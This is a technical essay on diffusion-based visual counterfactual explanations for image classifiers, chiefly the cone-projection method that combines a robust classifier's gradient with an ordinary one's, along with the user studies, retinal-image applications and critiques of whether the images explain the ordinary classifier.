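When guided by an ordinary Swin transformer, DVCE hardly changed a photograph of a ladybug, yet the Swin classified the result as a weevil with 99% confidence. Guided by a robust ResNet-50, DVCE visibly changed the insect, and the ResNet-50's confidence was about 100%. Augustin and colleagues found that the ordinary classifier still failed when they averaged its gradient over several altered copies of the denoised estimate.

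The Swin and the ResNet-50 differ in more than robustness, so this comparison can't isolate its effect. Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022) made a cleaner comparison in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, editing photographs with ordinary and robust versions of a ResNet-50 and no diffusion model. The edits made the ordinary version highly confident in the target class without adding any visible features of that class, while the robust versions became confident only when such features appeared.

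Their method changes the pixels directly. It looks for the image with the highest probability of the target class within a fixed distance of the photograph:

$$\max_x\ \log p(y\mid x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Big(\sum_i |x_i-x_{\text{orig},i}|^{1.5}\Big)^{1/1.5}\le r$$

The exponent 1.5 is a compromise between 1 and 2. An exponent of 2, the usual Euclidean distance, made the search change the background as well as the object, while an exponent of 1 made it change a few pixels to extreme, unnatural colours. DVCE also uses an exponent of 1 in its distance term but doesn't seem to have this problem, presumably because the diffusion model removes isolated odd pixels.

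### How good are the edited images?

Augustin and colleagues compared DVCE with this sparse pixel search and with Blended Diffusion. They used all three methods to explain the same robust ResNet-50, which had been trained against Euclidean attacks and then fine-tuned against several kinds of attack. Because the classifier was the same throughout, the comparison tests the editing methods and doesn't measure the value of robustness.

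A method that leaves every photograph unchanged gets an excellent FID, so the team measured realism differently. They split groups of related classes into two halves, edited photographs from each half toward classes in the other, and compared the results with real photographs from the target half. Unchanged photographs score 41.5 on this test. The team also asked 20 machine learning researchers to judge 44 edits. The last three rows of the table give the percentage of judgments in which participants said an image had each property.

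| Measure | DVCE | Sparse pixel search | Blended Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID (lower is better) | 17.6 | 25.6 | 27.9 |
| Classifier's mean confidence in the target class | 0.932 | 0.945 | 0.825 |
| Euclidean distance from the photograph | 48 | 26 | 108 |
| Perceptual distance (LPIPS) | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| Shows meaningful features of the target class (%) | 62.0 | 48.4 | 38.7 |
| Looks realistic (%) | 34.7 | 24.6 | 52.2 |
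| Changes are subtle but understandable (%) | 45.0 | 50.6 | 31.0 |

DVCE has the best FID and most often shows meaningful features. The sparse search stays closer to the photograph, as expected from a method with a hard limit on distance. So the diffusion model makes the edits more recognizable but changes the photograph more.

Participants rated Blended Diffusion's images as the most realistic, although DVCE had a better FID. They could call an image realistic even if it didn't show the target class, and Blended Diffusion sometimes changed almost nothing. When it was used to turn a siamang into a gorilla, 80% of participants found the image realistic but only 20% saw meaningful gorilla features. Still, participants called DVCE's images realistic only about a third of the time, so its better FID doesn't mean that its edits pass for photographs. Augustin and colleagues report that some of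 DVCE's edits are blurry and that others fail because the target class looks too different from the original.

The robust ResNet-50 gave DVCE's images an average confidence of 93% over the full test, but participants saw meaningful features in only 62% of their judgments. High confidence from a robust classifier is therefore not enough to show that an edit worked.

Reznik and colleagues provide stronger evidence of this mismatch. They searched the inputs of the image generator BigGAN for pictures that two robust classifiers assigned to different classes, and asked 60 people to choose between the two classes. The four classifiers used to make the pictures necessarily agreed with people about half the time, because each picture split two classifiers and a person could agree with only one. A fairer test used 17 other robust classifiers, which matched people's choices 67.3% of the time, while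 people matched one another 81.3% of the time. The researchers chose the pictures to be difficult for robust classifiers, so the gap on ordinary photographs is probably smaller. But counterfactual methods also search for images that a classifier labels confidently, and that search can produce images on which the classifier and people disagree.

Such disagreements can be useful in an explanation. When Boreiko and colleagues edited photographs toward the apple class "granny smith", the robust ResNet-50 became more confident as text resembling a watermark appeared. They traced this to a bias in the training photographs. Their sparse search uses no generative model, so the text could not have come from a learned prior. Augustin and colleagues found the same text with DVCE. They also reproduced two other unintended features from the earlier work: cages in images of white sharks, and human hands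 and faces in images of tench, a fish that anglers often hold up for the camera. Agreement between the two methods is good evidence that these features come from the classifier and not from the diffusion model.

### The accuracy cost

A robust classifier can thus be explained using its own gradients, without a second classifier whose influence would have to be ruled out. But people rarely want to explain robust classifiers, which are less accurate than the best ordinary ones. Boreiko and colleagues report that the ResNet-50 trained against Euclidean attacks classifies 57.9% of ImageNet test images correctly, and 57.5% after the fine-tuning that produced DVCE's version. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) reports 87.8% for the largest ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, and 87.5% for ConvNeXt-L, one of the ordinary classifiers that Augustin and colleagues wanted to explain.

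Robustness accounts for about 18 points of this 30-point gap, since an ordinary ResNet-50, which has the same design as the robust one, reaches 76.1%. The rest comes from ConvNeXt's newer architecture, greater size, extra training data and larger input images.

Bunzel reports that the accuracy gap between the average robust ImageNet classifier and the best ordinary one has since narrowed, from 25 points in 2019 to about 14 in 2024. Robust classifiers published in 2019 averaged 62.6%, against 87.5% for the best ordinary classifier of the time. For 2024 the figures were 77.4% and 91.0%. The most robust classifier in the comparison, a Swin-L, reaches 78.8% accuracy, and the most accurate robust one is 9.5 points behind the best ordinary classifier.

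Bunzel published these figures in July 2026, but the newest robust classifier in them dates from 2024. The four strong robust classifiers that Reznik and colleagues tested in November 2026 fall in a similar range, from 71.0% to 79.7%. Adversarial training of a very large network on web-scale data has reached 83.9%, still about seven points below the best ordinary result. Few people could afford to repeat that training just to get explanations.

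Bunzel reports an average gap of 8.5 points between robust and ordinary classifiers of the same architecture. This may be an underestimate, because the ordinary baseline for some architectures uses the original training recipe, and later recipes give higher accuracy.

The difference in accuracy also sets a minimum rate at which two classifiers disagree. If one is right on 57.5% of test images and another on 87.5%, they must disagree on at least 30% of them. Even the robust Swin-L and the best ordinary classifier must disagree on at least 12%. They may disagree far more often, and they can give the same answer for different reasons. A counterfactual image for a robust classifier is therefore weak evidence about an ordinary one. That is why Augustin and colleagues developed cone projection, which limits the robust gradient to directions within a fixed angle of the ordinary classifier's gradient.

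## How can a robust classifier's gradient be combined with an ordinary one's?

Cone projection combines the two gradients at every sampling step by turning the robust classifier's gradient toward the ordinary classifier's until they are at most 30° apart. Guidance with the combined gradient can add recognizable features to photographs that the ordinary gradient alone would barely change, and the ordinary classifier usually still becomes confident in the target class. But the method constrains only the direction of each step, so the visible features may not be the ones that raise the ordinary classifier's score.

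### The procedure

The ordinary classifier is the explained classifier, whose behaviour the images are meant to reveal. The robust one is an auxiliary robust classifier, which only helps to make the images. Augustin and colleagues used the same robust ResNet-50 for this as in their other experiments. Each sampling step goes as follows:

1. Compute the denoised estimate and show it to both classifiers.
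2. For each classifier, compute the gradient of the target class's log-probability with respect to the noisy image. Call the explained classifier's gradient $v$ and the robust one's $w$.
3. If $w$ lies within 30° of $v$, keep it.
4. Otherwise, move $w$ to the edge of the cone, which contains all directions within 30° of $v$.
5. Divide the result by its length and use it as the class gradient in DVCE's update.

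The denoised estimate is essential here. When Väth and colleagues gave the classifiers the noisy image instead, target accuracy fell from 95% to 37% for an ordinary ConvNeXt and from 90% to 35% for an ordinary Swin transformer.

The formula for the third and fourth steps, with $\alpha=30°$, is

$$P(w)=\begin{cases}\langle u,w\rangle\,u & \text{if the angle between } v \text{ and } w \text{ exceeds } \alpha\\ w & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

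where

$$u=\cos\alpha\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}+\sin\alpha\,\frac{w_\perp}{\|w_\perp\|},\qquad w_\perp=w-\frac{\langle w,v\rangle}{\langle v,v\rangle}\,v$$

Here $w_\perp$ is the component of $w$ perpendicular to $v$, and $u$ is a unit vector on the edge of the cone, on the side nearest $w$. The dot product $\langle u,w\rangle$ sets the length of the result, but the last step discards this length, so only the sign of the dot product matters.

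*Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (Farid, Schrodi and colleagues, 2023) restates the formula with $v$ in place of $w$ in the second line, so it uses the explained classifier's gradient when the two gradients are close in angle. Augustin and colleagues' version is the correct projection, because projecting a vector onto a set that contains it leaves it unchanged. Their version is also continuous, whereas the output of the restated version changes direction abruptly by 30° when the angle falls below the threshold. The difference has little practical effect if the gradients are rarely that close.

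The second classifier makes sampling slower. On Augustin and colleagues' hardware, a batch of six images took five minutes with cone projection and three without.

### Perpendicular gradients

Two random directions in the pixel space of a 256 by 256 image are almost perpendicular, with an angle that typically differs from 90° by little more than a tenth of a degree. Gradients of classifiers trained for the same task aren't random, but Farid and colleagues found that most pairs were more than 60° apart, so the perpendicular case is a useful guide.

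If $v$ and $w$ are perpendicular, then $w_\perp=w$, and the direction after normalization is

$$u = 0.87\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}+0.5\,\frac{w}{\|w\|}$$

The combined gradient has a cosine of 0.87 with the explained classifier's gradient and 0.5 with the robust classifier's. Squaring these gives 0.75 and 0.25, so three quarters of its squared length comes from the explained classifier.

Augustin and colleagues say that the projection is meant to reduce the noise in the ordinary gradient, and Oueslati and colleagues describe it as stabilizing the guidance. But when the two gradients are perpendicular, the projection keeps the whole ordinary gradient, including its noise, at 87% of its previous strength. Any new visible features come from the robust component.

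The angle of the cone sets the size of this component. For perpendicular gradients, the split is:

| Cone angle | Cosine with explained classifier's gradient | Cosine with robust gradient | Robust share of squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1° | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.03% |
| 15° | 0.97 | 0.26 | 7% |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 50° | 0.64 | 0.77 | 59% |

Augustin and colleagues tried angles from 1° to 50° on ConvNeXt. The images often showed no features of the target class at 15° or less, but all of their examples showed some at 30° or more. They chose 30° by eye, to stay as close as possible to the explained classifier's gradient while still getting visible features. There is no theoretical reason for choosing exactly 30°.

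### Does the explained classifier's score always rise?

For most pairs of gradients, but not all, the projected gradient is an ascent direction for the explained classifier at any cone angle below 90°. A small enough step along an ascent direction raises the log-probability of the target class. Augustin and colleagues state that the projected gradient is always an ascent direction at these angles.

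Let $\theta$ be the angle between $v$ and $w$. When $\theta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the dot product in the formula is

$$\langle u,w\rangle=\|w\|\cos(\theta-\alpha)$$

This is positive as long as $\theta$ is below $90°+\alpha$, which is 120° for the standard cone. The step then points along $u$, and the explained classifier's log-probability rises at 87% of the fastest possible rate. If the robust gradient is already inside the cone, the rate is at least 87%.

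Above 120°, the dot product is negative and the formula returns a vector pointing along $-u$. At 130°, for example, this vector has a cosine of −0.87 with the explained classifier's gradient, so the step lowers the score it should raise. A true projection would give zero, because every direction in the cone is more than 90° from $w$, so the closest point is the cone's tip. A zero vector can't be normalized, so an implementation would need a separate rule for this case, such as using $v$ alone.

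With the formula given by Augustin and colleagues, the dot product of the projected gradient with $w$ outside the cone is $\langle u,w\rangle^2$. This is never negative, so to first order a step never lowers the robust classifier's score, though it can lower the explained classifier's score. Augustin and colleagues state the reverse, that the projected gradient need not raise the robust classifier's score.

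The error probably matters little in practice. An angle above 120° means a cosine below −0.5, which is more than 200 standard deviations from the mean for random directions. It would arise only if changes that raise one classifier's score for the target class systematically lowered the other's.

Even below 120°, the guarantee covers only the class gradient. DVCE gives its distance term a larger weight, 0.15 against 0.1, so a distance gradient within about 55° of $v$ more than cancels the rise in the explained classifier's score. The sampler then multiplies the sum by the diffusion model's variances, which can differ between pixels and change the direction again. The image also moves by a finite amount and receives random noise. A single sampling step can therefore lower the score even when the projection works as intended.

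### Which features appear

Even if every step raises the score, the visible changes can have little to do with the rise, as the earlier linear example shows. In that example, a ladybug's spots have weight 1 in the explained classifier's score, and about 197,000 meaningless directions have weight 0.01 each. Suppose also that the leaf under the ladybug has weight 0, so the explained classifier ignores it. The table shows how far the spots and the leaf move when guidance raises the score by 10, depending on what the auxiliary robust classifier responds to.

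| Guidance | Movement of spots | Movement of leaf | Share of score gain from spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained classifier alone | 0.48 | 0 | 5% |
| Cone, robust gradient points to spots | 1.72 | 0 | 17% |
| Cone, robust gradient points to leaf | 0.48 | 1.27 | 5% |

If both classifiers respond to the spots, cone projection moves the spots more than three times as far, so a person is more likely to see what the explained classifier uses. Most of the gain in score still comes from changes in meaningless directions, but those changes remain faint.

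If the robust classifier responds to the leaf instead, the leaf changes more than twice as much as the spots. Someone looking at the finished image would conclude that the leaf matters to the explained classifier, although it contributes nothing to the score. Every step in this example follows an ascent direction, so the guarantee holds in both cases.

Real classifiers aren't linear, and the sampler recomputes both gradients at every step, so a feature that doesn't affect the explained classifier at first may begin to affect it once it is partly drawn. Whether this happens depends on the classifiers and has to be tested by experiment.

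### Results on ordinary ImageNet classifiers

The ordinary Swin transformer, guiding alone, hardly changed the ladybug photograph, yet it was 99% confident that the result was a weevil. When Augustin and colleagues used cone projection on the same photograph, the Swin was again 99% confident, but the insect had visibly changed. For a ringlet butterfly edited toward "monarch", confidence reached only 47% with the Swin alone, 98% with cone projection, and about 100% with the robust classifier alone.

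Augustin and colleagues also applied cone projection, with the same settings, to ConvNeXt and to an EfficientNet trained partly on unlabelled images. ConvNeXt gave the target class 99% confidence when a chimpanzee was turned into an orangutan and 98% when the same chimpanzee was turned into a gorilla. In edits between types of building, such as stupas and churches, the images for all three ordinary classifiers changed mostly in the roofs and towers. Augustin and colleagues interpret these as the most important features for the classifiers, but they may just be where such buildings differ most.

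Some of the edits revealed unintended features. Images edited toward "bee" gained flowers instead of a bee, and images edited toward "tiger cat" gained the face of a tiger. Both results are consistent with errors or biases in the training data. Flowers often take up more of the picture than the bee, and some photographs labelled "tiger cat" show tigers.

The text that the robust ResNet-50 adds to "granny smith" images did not appear when Augustin and colleagues explained ConvNeXt or Swin. Both had first been trained on a larger version of ImageNet, which may have weakened the association between the class and text. The text's absence is some evidence that the explained classifier affects which features appear. However, cone projection also reduces the robust gradient's influence, so a weak feature might disappear whichever ordinary classifier is explained.

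Another test replaced the auxiliary ResNet-50 with each of two robust transformers. This changed the images about as much as starting the sampler from different random noise does. The method therefore doesn't seem to depend much on the choice of auxiliary classifier, at least among these three, which were all fine-tuned against the same kinds of attack.

All of this evidence consists of selected examples. Augustin and colleagues' measurements and user study covered only a robust classifier without cone projection. Väth and colleagues later tested DVCE on ordinary classifiers with and without cone projection. They used 300 photographs from six classes and edited each photograph toward a similar class. The table gives percentages except in the last row. ConvNeXt and the Swin serve as oracles for each other.

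| Measure | ConvNeXt, with cone | ConvNeXt, without | Swin, with cone | Swin, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target accuracy | 95 | 83 | 90 | 71 |
| Oracle target accuracy, Swin or ConvNeXt | 54 | 20 | 64 | 28 |
| Oracle target accuracy, AlexNet | 36 | 6 | 41 | 11 |
| Perceptual distance from photograph (LPIPS) | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

Without cone projection, most of the images were classified as the target class by the explained classifier but not by the oracles, as expected of adversarial examples. Cone projection raised oracle target accuracy by 30 to 36 percentage points, so it adds features that other classifiers associate with the target class. Accuracy was still lower than with guidance by the robust classifier alone, which reached 66% to 76%.

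Väth and colleagues point out that low oracle accuracy does not necessarily mean the method is flawed. If a classifier responds to faint patterns, a faithful explanation of it should include them. High oracle accuracy shows that class features are present, but not which classifier they came from.

The rise in target accuracy is more informative because it suggests that ConvNeXt and the Swin respond to some of the features the robust component adds. Cone projection usually weakens the explained classifier's own component of each step, so the additional successes probably come from the robust component.

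The one exception was SimCLR, a classifier built on features learned without labels, for which target accuracy was 45% with cone projection and 57% without. Väth and colleagues suspect that its gradients point in a very different direction from the robust classifier's, so the compromise direction is useful for neither classifier.

Target accuracy also depends on how similar the target class is to the original. With cone projection, it fell from 95% to 72% for ConvNeXt and from 90% to 55% for the Swin when the classes were less similar, such as an animal and a food. On a larger set of 10,000 ImageNet photographs, again with similar classes, Farid and colleagues measured a target accuracy of 84.0% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

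### Retinal images

The most detailed human evaluation of cone projection comes from a medical paper, *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals* (2025). Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues applied the method to photographs of the back of the eye (fundus photographs). They edited images of healthy eyes to show diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and edited images of diseased eyes to look healthy. They also worked with optical coherence tomography (OCT), which produces cross-sections of the retina.

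An unconditional diffusion model, an ordinary ResNet-50 and a robust ResNet-50 were trained for fundus photographs, and another set of three for OCT scans. The fundus classifiers were trained on about 47,000 photographs and the OCT classifiers on about 71,000 scans. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for the individual classes.

| Task | Measure | Ordinary (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
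| Fundus, two classes | Accuracy | 92.39 | 90.03 |
| | Balanced accuracy | 80.67 | 74.35 |
| Fundus, five classes | Accuracy | 86.65 | 83.69 |
| OCT, four classes | Accuracy | 96.35 | 95.03 |
| | Balanced accuracy | 95.87 | 93.29 |

In the two-class fundus task, balanced accuracy is a better measure than plain accuracy because about 89.5% of the test photographs belong to the "normal" class, which includes mild disease. A classifier that always predicted "normal" would be nearly as accurate as the robust one.

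The fundus classifier's robust training was also very light, allowing a total Euclidean change of only 0.01, a fiftieth of the limit for OCT. But training started from the weights of a robust ImageNet classifier, and much of the gradients' visible structure may come from those weights.

Ilanchezian and colleagues visually compared ordinary, robust and cone-projected guidance. When they edited images of healthy eyes to look diseased, the ordinary classifier produced hardly noticeable lesions. The robust classifier produced clear lesions resembling bleeding and small bulges in blood vessels, and cone projection did almost as well. When they edited images of diseased eyes to look healthy, all three methods removed lesions to a similar extent. A healthy-looking result is therefore weak evidence about the classifier, since the diffusion model may remove small lesions with little guidance.

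Ilanchezian and colleagues also varied the cone's angle. At 15° or less, images of healthy eyes gained no signs of disease, but above 30° they gained realistic lesions. This is close to the result on ImageNet. They conclude that the robust classifier's gradients contribute significantly to producing the signs of disease.

With the chosen settings, the classifier being explained assigned the target class to 98.6% of the healthy eyes edited to look diseased and 86% of the diseased eyes edited to look healthy. Results were much worse for the most advanced stages of disease in the five-class task. Edits toward these stages usually added only a few scattered spots of bleeding, and the ordinary classifier gave the target class a probability below 25%. The researchers attribute this mainly to the small number of training photographs of advanced disease. These failures also show that a method designed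 to raise the score at each step may not reach the target class.

In the first user study, six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers, two of them authors, tried to pick out the generated image in sets of three. All the images made with the diffusion model used cone projection. Participants identified its fundus photographs 36.3% of the time, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. For images from an older method that changes pixels without a diffusion model, the ophthalmologists succeeded 90.4% of the time and the AI researchers 80.6%.

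OCT images were less convincing. Ophthalmologists identified them more often than chance for every class, including 66.7% of the scans edited to look healthy. These edits often filled cavities in the retina with suitable texture but left its thickness wrong. The explained classifier may have learned to rely on texture, or the diffusion model may have been unable to make such a large structural change, but the study's results can't distinguish between these explanations.

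The second study tested whether the changes had medical meaning. Five ophthalmologists judged whether 20 real and 20 generated fundus photographs showed disease serious enough for a referral. They were right on 81% of the real images and gave the intended answer for 78% of the generated ones. This is a better check than using a classifier as an oracle, because faint adversarial patterns are unlikely to influence a doctor. However, the sample was small, and the 78% comes from some of the method's best images, since the researchers selected generated images that more than five participants in the first study had mistaken for real.

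Neither user study included images guided by the ordinary or the robust classifier alone, so the studies don't show how much the cone projection contributes. They do show that diffusion guidance with the projection can produce realistic and medically meaningful fundus photographs, but the advantage over the older method may come mostly from the diffusion model.

How much this matters depends on what the images are for. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2023) wrote in a preprint of the same study, *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models*, that they wanted to explain the more accurate ordinary classifier with help from the robust one's gradients. The published version puts more emphasis on educating patients and training doctors. A realistic lesion is valuable for those uses whichever classifier it came from, but its origin matters if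 the goal is to explain the ordinary classifier. The published version acknowledges that the features may depend partly on how the auxiliary classifier was made robust.

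## Do the images explain the ordinary classifier or the robust one?

Images made with cone projection are reliable evidence of the score the ordinary classifier gives them, but much weaker evidence of which features it uses. The auxiliary robust classifier can produce features of the target class by itself, even when the ordinary classifier has learned nothing. A trained ordinary classifier seems to influence the result, but we can't tell from the experiments so far which visible features are due to it.

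### What an image can be evidence for

With cone projection, the Swin transformer called an edited ladybug a weevil with 99% confidence, and the insect had visibly changed. Someone looking at that image might draw any of three conclusions:

- Score: the Swin gives this image a high probability of "weevil".
- Use: the visible changes to the insect are part of the reason.
- Priority: of all the features that could make the Swin answer "weevil", it responds most strongly to these.

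Using an auxiliary classifier doesn't undermine the score claim. The Swin's probability for the finished image doesn't depend on how the image was made, and anyone can check it by giving the Swin the image.

The use claim is harder to check because the image contains both visible and faint changes, and either could have raised the score. In the 2024 version of their paper, Farid and colleagues put squares of the original photograph back into an edited image, one at a time, and measured how the prediction changed. This finds the regions that affect the prediction, but each square removes the visible feature together with any faint pattern in the same place, so the test can't separate their effects.

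A better test adds the feature by an unrelated method. Farid and colleagues made images for a face classifier which suggested that glasses shifted its output toward "old". To test this, they used InstructPix2Pix, an image editor that follows written instructions, to add glasses to 50 young faces and remove them from 50 old ones. The classifier's output moved 7.6% toward "old" in the first group and 8.7% toward "young" in the second. Other images suggested that an ordinary ResNet-50 fails to recognize young bald eagles because they don't yet have white heads. It misclassified 88% of 50 photographs of young bald eagles from the internet, compared with its usual error rate of about 24%. Farid and colleagues made their images without an auxiliary robust classifier, but the same tests would work on features drawn with one.

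The priority claim also requires a comparison with features that the image doesn't show. An auxiliary classifier interferes with this comparison because it affects which features become visible.

### Removing the explained classifier

Farid and colleagues raise the main objection to cone projection, arguing that the auxiliary classifier confounds the images. They measured the angle between the two classifiers' gradients while editing 100 photographs over 100 sampling steps each, and the angle exceeded 60° for 97.73% of the pairs. The projection therefore altered the robust gradient at nearly every step.

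Farid and colleagues also removed the explained classifier and guided the diffusion with only the robust one. In their examples, the images looked much the same with and without the explained classifier, including a rooster edited toward "ostrich" and a chickadee edited toward "goldfinch". They conclude that nobody can tell from such images what features the explained classifier has learned. The 2024 version of the paper keeps this comparison but omits the angle measurement.

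The angles are weaker evidence than they seem. When the gradients of the explained and robust classifiers are $\theta$ apart, the projected gradient lies 30° from the explained classifier's gradient and $\theta-30°$ from the robust one's. It is therefore closer to the explained classifier's gradient when $\theta$ is above 60°. By angle alone, the explained classifier should dominate at least 97.73% of the steps.

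A large angle doesn't show that the classifiers rely mainly on different features, either. In the linear ladybug example, a robust gradient that points exactly at the spots is 77° from the ordinary gradient, even though the spots have by far the largest weight in the ordinary classifier's score. The angle is large only because the ordinary classifier also responds weakly to nearly 200,000 meaningless directions.

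The image comparison is more damaging, but it relies on selected examples and has no numerical measure of similarity. Both versions of each image also share a photograph, a diffusion model, a distance term and a target class, which would make them somewhat alike anyway. A stronger test keeps cone projection but replaces the classifier being explained with an untrained network.

### An untrained network in its place

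Väth and colleagues ran this test as part of a larger experiment. They edited 300 photographs toward each of 11 target classes for seven explained classifiers in four settings, producing 92,400 images. The four settings came from switching cone projection and the denoised estimate on and off. One of the seven classifiers was an AlexNet with random weights.

The table covers the edits toward similar classes, such as cheetah to leopard. The last five columns give oracle target accuracy, the percentage of images that each oracle assigned to the target class. "Noisy input" means that the guiding classifiers received the noisy image instead of the denoised estimate. The robust ResNet-50 is also the auxiliary classifier, so it isn't an independent oracle. The UNet is a classifier trained on noisy images.

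| Explained classifier | Setting | Target accuracy | AlexNet | UNet | ConvNeXt | Swin | Robust ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained AlexNet | Cone | 0 | 23 | 22 | 17 | 14 | 21 |
| | No cone | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| SimCLR | Cone, noisy input | 0 | 24 | 22 | 15 | 14 | 22 |
| ConvNeXt | Cone | 95 | 36 | 40 | – | 54 | 28 |
| | No cone | 83 | 6 | 5 | – | 20 | 1 |
| | Cone, noisy input | 37 | 29 | 25 | – | 24 | 22 |
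| Swin | Cone | 90 | 41 | 45 | 64 | – | 30 |
| | No cone | 71 | 11 | 6 | 28 | – | 1 |
| | Cone, noisy input | 35 | 29 | 26 | 26 | – | 22 |

The oracles assigned 14% to 23% of the untrained network's images to the target class with cone projection, compared with at most 4% without it. The untrained network assigned none of the images to that class. Väth and colleagues conclude that the auxiliary classifier gave the process meaningful directions, and it is hard to see where else the class features could have come from.

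These figures also give a baseline for the trained classifiers, since they show roughly how often the auxiliary classifier succeeds when projection has reduced its strength and the other part of each step is useless. The rows with noisy input help check this baseline. The robust ResNet-50, guiding alone, reached the same target accuracy of 84% with or without the denoised estimate, so its gradient was still useful on noisy images, while those of SimCLR, ConvNeXt and the Swin mostly weren't. With noisy input, every oracle's figure for SimCLR was within two percentage points of its figure for the untrained network. The figures for ConvNeXt and the Swin were somewhat higher, which fits with these two classifiers' partial success at reaching the target class.

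With the denoised estimate, the UNet accepted 40% of ConvNeXt's images and 45% of Swin's, about twice the baseline of 22%, so the explained classifier makes a difference. With ConvNeXt alone, the UNet accepted only 5%. If the two classifiers had succeeded independently, the combined figure would have been about 26% instead of 40%.

The higher figure could mean that both classifiers respond to some of the same features, and their combined guidance makes these features strong enough for the oracle to recognize. It could also mean that ConvNeXt's faint patterns affect the UNet too, and make it assign the target class to images that the auxiliary classifier has already brought close to that class. The oracle figures don't show which explanation is right. They also come from only six pairs of classes and vary widely between them, with standard deviations of 13 to 20 points for the UNet figures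 above in the cone setting.

When Väth and colleagues used less similar target classes, only 5% to 8% of the untrained network's images reached the target class. So the auxiliary classifier by itself is most effective on similar classes, which are the usual choice for counterfactual images.

### Why the smaller part of each step may be the visible one

When the two gradients are perpendicular, the ordinary classifier being explained supplies three quarters of each combined gradient's squared length. Yet the auxiliary robust classifier seems to supply much of what people see in the images. One possible explanation is that the robust classifier's contributions add up over successive steps, while the ordinary classifier's largely cancel.

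DVCE takes 100 sampling steps. Suppose every step has length 1, with a robust part of 0.5 and an ordinary part of 0.87. If the robust part always points the same way, it adds up to 50. If the ordinary part points in an unrelated direction each time, its sum grows only with the square root of the number of steps and reaches about $0.87\times\sqrt{100}\approx 9$. The total change would then come mostly from the robust part, even though the ordinary part is larger in every step.

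This is an idealized calculation, and the result depends on how unsteady the ordinary part really is. If its directions at different steps have an average cosine of $c$, its sum over $n$ steps has a typical length of

$$0.87\sqrt{n+n(n-1)\,c}$$

For 100 steps, this gives 29 at $c=0.1$ and 50 at about $c=0.33$, so the ordinary part doesn't have to be very steady to match the robust one.

The available measurements are mixed. In *GradCheck*, Vaeth and colleagues found that successive guidance vectors were almost perpendicular for an ordinary classifier and fairly steady for a noise-trained one. With the denoised estimate and Adam together, which gave the ordinary classifier's best images, the cosine between successive vectors quickly rose to almost one. In their later study, they observe that guidance already works somewhat like a moving average, because each step starts from the sum of the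 earlier ones, but that separately computed vectors can change direction sharply. These findings all fit the hypothesis.

However, DVCE always uses the denoised estimate, and in *GradCheck* this alone made the ordinary classifier's successive vectors much more similar. High similarity between neighbouring steps wouldn't rule out the hypothesis, because vectors from steps further apart may be less similar. If the cosine between two vectors is multiplied by 0.9 for each step separating them, the ordinary part still adds up to only about 36. But nobody knows whether the robust part is as steady as the calculation assumes. The steady classifier in *GradCheck* was noise-trained, not adversarially trained.

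The ordinary gradient's changes may stay faint even without cancellation. In the linear example, this gradient is the same at every step, so nothing cancels, but its changes are still faint because they are spread over so many directions. Spreading and cancellation could both contribute, and the diffusion model may also erase some faint changes between steps. To find out, researchers could record the robust and ordinary parts of each step separately, add up each series and view the two sums as images.

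### How strong are the replies?

Nearly every class gradient that cone projection produces is an ascent direction for the explained classifier. Defenders of the method can cite this, but it concerns only the classifier's score, as the leaf in the linear example showed.

Väth and colleagues propose, as a safeguard, rejecting any image that the explained classifier doesn't assign to the target class. This would remove all of the untrained network's images, but only 5% of ConvNeXt's and 10% of Swin's. It enforces the score claim but doesn't test the use claim, because an image with an irrelevant leaf still passes if the faint changes have raised the score enough.

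A better reply is that the images depend on which classifier is being explained. Augustin and colleagues show differences between the images for the Swin, ConvNeXt and an EfficientNet, all made with the same auxiliary classifier. Exchanging the auxiliary classifier, by contrast, changed the images about as much as new random noise did. This suggests that the explained classifier is in control, but there are two problems with that reading:

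- The three auxiliary classifiers had the same robust fine-tuning and recognize the same 1,000 classes, so they may simply draw similar features. The exchange shows that the choice among them matters little, while the untrained network shows that using one at all matters a lot.
- A meaningless gradient can also change an image. It can push the sampler onto a different path, much as new random noise does, without revealing any feature that the classifier uses. Augustin and colleagues don't measure whether images for different explained classifiers differ by more than this.

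Unintended features look like more specific evidence, so it matters which classifier produced each of them. Augustin and colleagues report the following:

| Target class | Unintended feature | Robust ResNet-50 guiding alone | Swin and ConvNeXt with cone projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granny smith | Text | Yes | No |
| White shark | Cages | Yes | In some cases |
| Tench | Human faces and hands | Yes | In some cases |
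| Bee | Flowers without a bee | Yes | Yes, to varying degrees |
| Tiger cat | Face of a tiger | Yes | Yes, to varying degrees |

Every unintended feature that appeared for an ordinary classifier also appeared when the robust classifier guided the diffusion alone. The robust classifier may have produced all of these features, or all the classifiers may have learned the same mistakes from the same photographs, which is quite plausible for the bees and the tiger cats. The examples are useful for finding flaws in ImageNet, but they don't establish that a particular ordinary classifier relies on a particular feature. A feature that appears for the ordinary classifier and never for the robust one would be stronger evidence.

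### Is noise the true answer?

Perhaps the mistake is to want recognizable features at all. If an ordinary classifier changes its answer because of faint noise, then noise is the honest explanation, and an image full of clear features flatters the classifier. *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023) gives a precise form to a similar idea. It calls a counterfactual $x'$ faithful if it follows the distribution that the classifier itself has learned for the target class $y^+$:

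$$x' \sim p_\theta(x\mid y^+)$$

The distribution comes from the energy-based interpretation of a classifier, and the paper samples from it by following the energy's gradient with added noise. An ordinary classifier can assign its highest density to unnatural images, in which case its faithful counterfactuals would look unnatural too. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) likewise warns that counterfactuals made with generative models often don't match the classifier's actual decision logic.

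Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, agree that fidelity to the features the classifier uses matters more than image quality. But they count adversarial examples as failures of fidelity, because such examples exploit local irregularities that don't represent the classifier's broader behavior.

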